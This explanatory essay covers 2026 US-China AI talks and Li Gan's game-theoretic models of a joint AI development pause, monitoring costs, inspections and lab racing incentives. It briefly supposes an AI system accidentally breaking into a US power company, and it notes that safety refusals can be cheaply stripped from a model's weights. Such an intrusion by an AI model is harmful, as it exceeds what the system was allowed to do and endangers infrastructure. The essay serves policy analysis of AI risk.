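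The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, during talks in the United States shortly before the September summit. At the summit, the leaders turned this into a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same terms from the Chinese side. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government said which incidents would be serious enough to report.

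Before the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. A few days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

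Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who approves an AI system's list of targets without reading it might satisfy the wording.

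The two countries kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. It has also ordered the removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. These restrictions are compatible with an incident channel, which could be very useful. If a Chinese AI system accidentally broke into an American power company, for example, Beijing could warn Washington before Washington retaliated. A pause in development would require much more: a limit on both countries, a way to check compliance, and enough time to respond if either cheated.

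### How long could a pause last?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies these requirements in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". Under this plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040.

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress depends on two things:

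speed of progress = productivity of research × √(computing power used for research).

Better AI makes research ten times as productive over the whole period. Computing power doubles every six months, but the speed of progress grows only with the square root of computing power, so four times as much computing power doubles the speed. At full speed, takeoff takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months.

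Each month also carries some risk of catastrophe, which rises with the AI's capability and with the speed of progress. A year of safety research at the normal rate removes about 64% of the risk at every later stage. With one country developing AI at full speed, the total risk is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project and treats them as assumptions about a scenario, not as estimates.

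A second country starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through knowledge spillovers, which close about a tenth of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months rather than six to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the follower is 30 units behind. Its own research adds 1 unit a month, and spillovers close 13.3% of the remaining gap each month, which is 4 units a month at first. As the gap shrinks, so do the spillovers. They add only 2 units a month when the gap is 15 units, and almost nothing near the end. The follower therefore takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at its initial speed of 5 units a month.

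The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's model, this would lower the risk of catastrophe from 80%, when both countries race, to 29%. A joint pause of the same length would lower it only slightly further, to 27%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a 24-month pause would lower the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff. If the second country's AI remains dangerous until that country also completes takeoff, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a risk of 79%.

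A joint pause becomes harder to maintain over time. Both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster the trailing country can catch up by cheating. After 24 months, it needs less than six months to draw level instead of 12.

Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country cheats while its rival keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

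If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up racing, so the cheat gets 1 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to remove the temptation, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying. With a monitoring intensity of *m* and *w* months in which to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is

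1 − e^(−*mw*).

When *w* falls by half, *m* has to double. Each country gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 from a pause, so it will not pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, which costs it 27*m*.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

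The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 at month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause, and after that the two governments would no longer choose to cooperate. If monitoring cost half as much, they could cooperate until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, they would never start cooperating.

A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but it may be too low for a real government, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To catch 90% of violations in time, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that would cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it would gain.

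### Which assumptions matter most?

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Some changes to the assumptions move it a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
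| Takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Spillovers provide 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control over AI in a race instead of 50% | 2.9 |

The share of progress that comes from spillovers is especially important for China. The follower in Gan's example does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed, which would require only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Kahl estimates that Chinese firms have about a seventh as much computing power as American ones. If both countries used the same share of it for research, Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of computing power, would put China's own research at about 38% of the American speed. Cooperation would then end somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8. The example's six-month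 lag, however, is close to recent measurements of Chinese models.

Both higher and lower risk can shorten the period in which the two countries can cooperate. The payoffs in the example assume that a race between them carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but Gan's takeoff model puts it at 80%. With the higher figure, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme, so its threat to restart is not credible. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once.

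Gan also assumes that a follower gains a great deal by overtaking a paused leader, even briefly. But in his model, a leader that waits out all 36 months still completes takeoff first even if the follower cheats from the start, because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is in front. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if it can use a temporary lead, for example to attack. If a short lead doesn't bring a decisive strategic advantage, a pause should be easier to maintain.

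The more general finding, that growing computing power leaves less time to respond, does not depend on a particular date. Gan suggests requiring faster detection as a pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. Limiting the number of new chips would address the cause more directly but leave fewer chips for ordinary customers.

### Why companies go faster than they would together

Governments would also have to restrain their own companies. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the same takeoff model to three competing laboratories. When they race, each uses half its computing power to improve its AI, takeoff lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, that share falls to 0.06%, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%.

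The gap comes from how each laboratory values delay. Suppose we measure danger in units roughly equal to percentage points when the risk is small. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 units, the assumed loss from waiting. A laboratory that decides alone counts only its own third of the danger it creates, which triples the threshold to 0.75. Its fear of losing the market to a rival that arrives first adds another 7.5. It therefore waits only if a month's delay removes at least about 8.3 units.

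The 18 months are an assumption here too, because Gan adjusted the reward for arriving early until the laboratories chose to spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months depend on how dangerous AI is. If full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The calculation also counts only the companies' interests, not those of the patients and businesses that would wait four more years for better AI.

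In the model, the laboratories would slow down without a common rule if they all published every discovery immediately. A discovery by one would reach the others at once, so nobody could get ahead. Each laboratory would also weigh danger and speed correctly. A laboratory that speeds up while working separately gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only a third of the extra danger. If all of them share everything, its extra work brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, so its benefit also shrinks to a third.

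Real companies publish late and keep some work private, which restores some of the competition between them. American publications would also help Chinese laboratories, a problem the paper leaves out. A measure that eased competition between American companies could therefore reduce the American lead over China.

One company cannot do much alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57%.

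### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Gan also applies his model to a real agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also agreed to have an outside auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

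Gan expects that devoting more computing power to safety would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. In his model, better safety can even encourage speed. If every laboratory devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, research rises from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed.

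This is a good argument that the accord does not remove the reason to race. But an auditor who found a serious fault could delay a particular model, and Gan acknowledges that he does not measure how well such oversight works. The accord includes no Chinese companies for now, but it could make a later agreement with China easier, since inspectors need records and procedures to check.

A government that wanted to slow its AI laboratories would probably have to do so by law, because companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could break competition rules. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise competition concerns.

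Laws would not remove the problem completely, because a company could break them without its government's knowledge, and the rival government might not believe that it hadn't known. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Each government would therefore have to answer for its companies, whether or not it controlled them.

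### Secret projects and the risks of inspection

Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies could train models only in audited facilities. The hardest part is showing that no undeclared facilities exist. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. They also think the technology for checking what a known AI system can do is immature.

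Defenders of an agreement can reply that it does not need perfect checks. Gan's 32% is one example, and the stag-hunt argument for a pause leads to a similar conclusion. But Gan assumes that inspectors never make false accusations. If they had a 2% chance of making one each month, the chance of at least one within 18 months would be about 30%, and any false accusation could restart the race.

Inspections can also expose secrets. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who learned how a model works could help their own country catch up, and a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include these risks. In his example, each country gains 1.5 from a pause and has a monitoring cost of 0.86 at the start, so it would refuse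 the pause if it valued the lost secrets at more than 0.64.

Rivals have nevertheless reached difficult agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons in the START treaty. A 1989 American assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered militarily, and having time to respond, and Gan's model uses the same logic. Almost every country has also joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris Agreement on greenhouse gases. An AI pause would have the advantage of needing only two main parties at first, both with a great deal to lose.

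START is the closest precedent, but missiles were easier to limit than AI would be. Satellites could see missile silos, and each side kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance of power. A secret AI project would look much like an ordinary data centre from above, and it might change the balance if a small lead is as valuable as some people expect. The Montreal Protocol shows that nearly all countries can give up a harmful product, but the chemicals it banned offered no military advantage. The Paris Agreement is an even weaker precedent, because governments set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

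### Can a country show that it will not abuse its lead?

China might fear an agreement, or the lack of one, because it does not know what the United States would do with superior AI. Patell and Guest ask how Washington could reassure China. They use "restraint" to mean a commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, rather than slower development. Such a commitment could also make a slowdown easier, because a country that feels safe in second place has less reason to race, cheat or attack the leader's data centres.

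Promises alone reveal little, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promises as one that did not. It would also accept some losses to look harmless. Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and it loses 5 by making a peaceful gesture. It would make the gesture, wait until it had the advantage, and then try to dominate. A deposit that it lost only if it broke its word would be better, because this would make aggression less profitable. But a deposit of 20 would still not stop a government that expected to gain 100. A new president could also have different aims from the one who made the promise.

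A more ambitious approach is to build AI that is unable to help one country dominate others, or that refuses to help. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest acknowledge that nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and that anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would also need to know that the model's successors had the same limits.

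Their best reply is that the United States may not need to provide complete reassurance. To take invented numbers, suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could make domination possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get such AI first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. China would put the overall risk at 10% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). If several imperfect measures halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 5%, which could be enough to prevent an attack if China would accept a risk of 8%. Modest measures could therefore work when the rival is uncertain, but they would do much less to reassure a rival that was already sure of American hostility.

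### Would even a good agreement give up too much?

Some opponents of a pause would object even if both countries kept to it. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

Gan's example assumes that a pause leaves each country with the same share of control over AI as a race would. An American who expects to win the race would reject that assumption. Suppose a race would give the United States 90% of the control, but a pause would let China keep half. With Gan's other numbers, racing is then worth 1.96 to the United States and a pause is worth 2.5. The gain of 0.54 is smaller than the 0.86 lost to monitoring, so the United States would refuse the pause. If it also put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 20%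 instead of 40%, racing would be worth 2.88, and it would refuse a pause even if monitoring took nothing away. The objection is reasonable for someone who thinks that the American lead is large and the danger moderate.

Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint about restraint by arguing that reassuring China would be in America's interest, because a war with a nearly equal power would be very damaging even if America won. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. Their argument supports giving up the ability to destroy a rival better than it supports giving up years of AI progress, since a country could promise not to attack and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

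China could also think a pause gave up too much, because it would stay in second place. If it expected to win only 40% of the control in a race, its gain from a pause in Gan's example would fall from 1.5 to 1.38, making cheating more tempting. Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspections. But more chips would help China catch up faster if it cheated, leaving the United States less time to respond.
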